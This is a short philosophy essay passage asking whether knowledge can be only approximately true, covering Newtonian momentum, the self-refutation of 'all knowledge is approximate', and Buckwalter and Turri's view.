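Philosophers have no agreed general measure of closeness to the truth, but the idea makes sense once people say what they are comparing and why. Physicists can do this for Newton's theory. At 1% of the speed of light, for example, its formula for momentum gives a result about 0.005% below Einstein's. This claim about the size of the difference is definite, and a person can know it without knowing anything false.

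### Is "all knowledge is approximate" only approximately true?

The thesis that everything people know is only approximately true, meaning near the truth but strictly false, has the same problem as universal skepticism, which is that nobody can know it while it is true. If the thesis is true, everything people know is false, so the thesis can't be one of the things they know. Fallibilism avoids this problem because "may be false" does not imply "is false".

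If it is strictly false that everything people know is only approximately true, then people know at least one thing that is exactly true. A person who thinks that falsehoods can be knowledge might reply that they know the thesis even though it is strictly false, but they would still have to drop the word "everything" from it.

This does little harm to the idea behind the thesis. "Nearly everything people know is only approximately true" could itself be exactly true, and someone could know it as one of the exceptions. Counting provides plenty of other candidates, because it often gives exact results where measuring does not. Ann can know that there are exactly twelve eggs in a box. Her knowledge also refutes the claim that people only ever know ranges. That claim does not refute itself, though, because a statement about ranges can be exactly true.

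If the thesis instead means that people only ever come close to *knowing* anything, it is universal skepticism in milder words. Someone who holds it can consistently answer "Do you know that?" with "Nearly", but then gives up the claim to have knowledge.

Buckwalter and Turri avoid these problems because they hold only that *some* approximations are knowledge. But *Knowledge and Truth* ends by noting an odd consequence of their view. The claim that knowledge requires truth may be close enough to the truth for the purposes of most philosophers who study knowledge. If so, those philosophers may know that knowledge requires truth, even though it does not on Buckwalter and Turri's view. They offer this as an explanation of why the standard view is so popular. It also means that learning that one side *knows* its view to be correct would not tell us which side is right.
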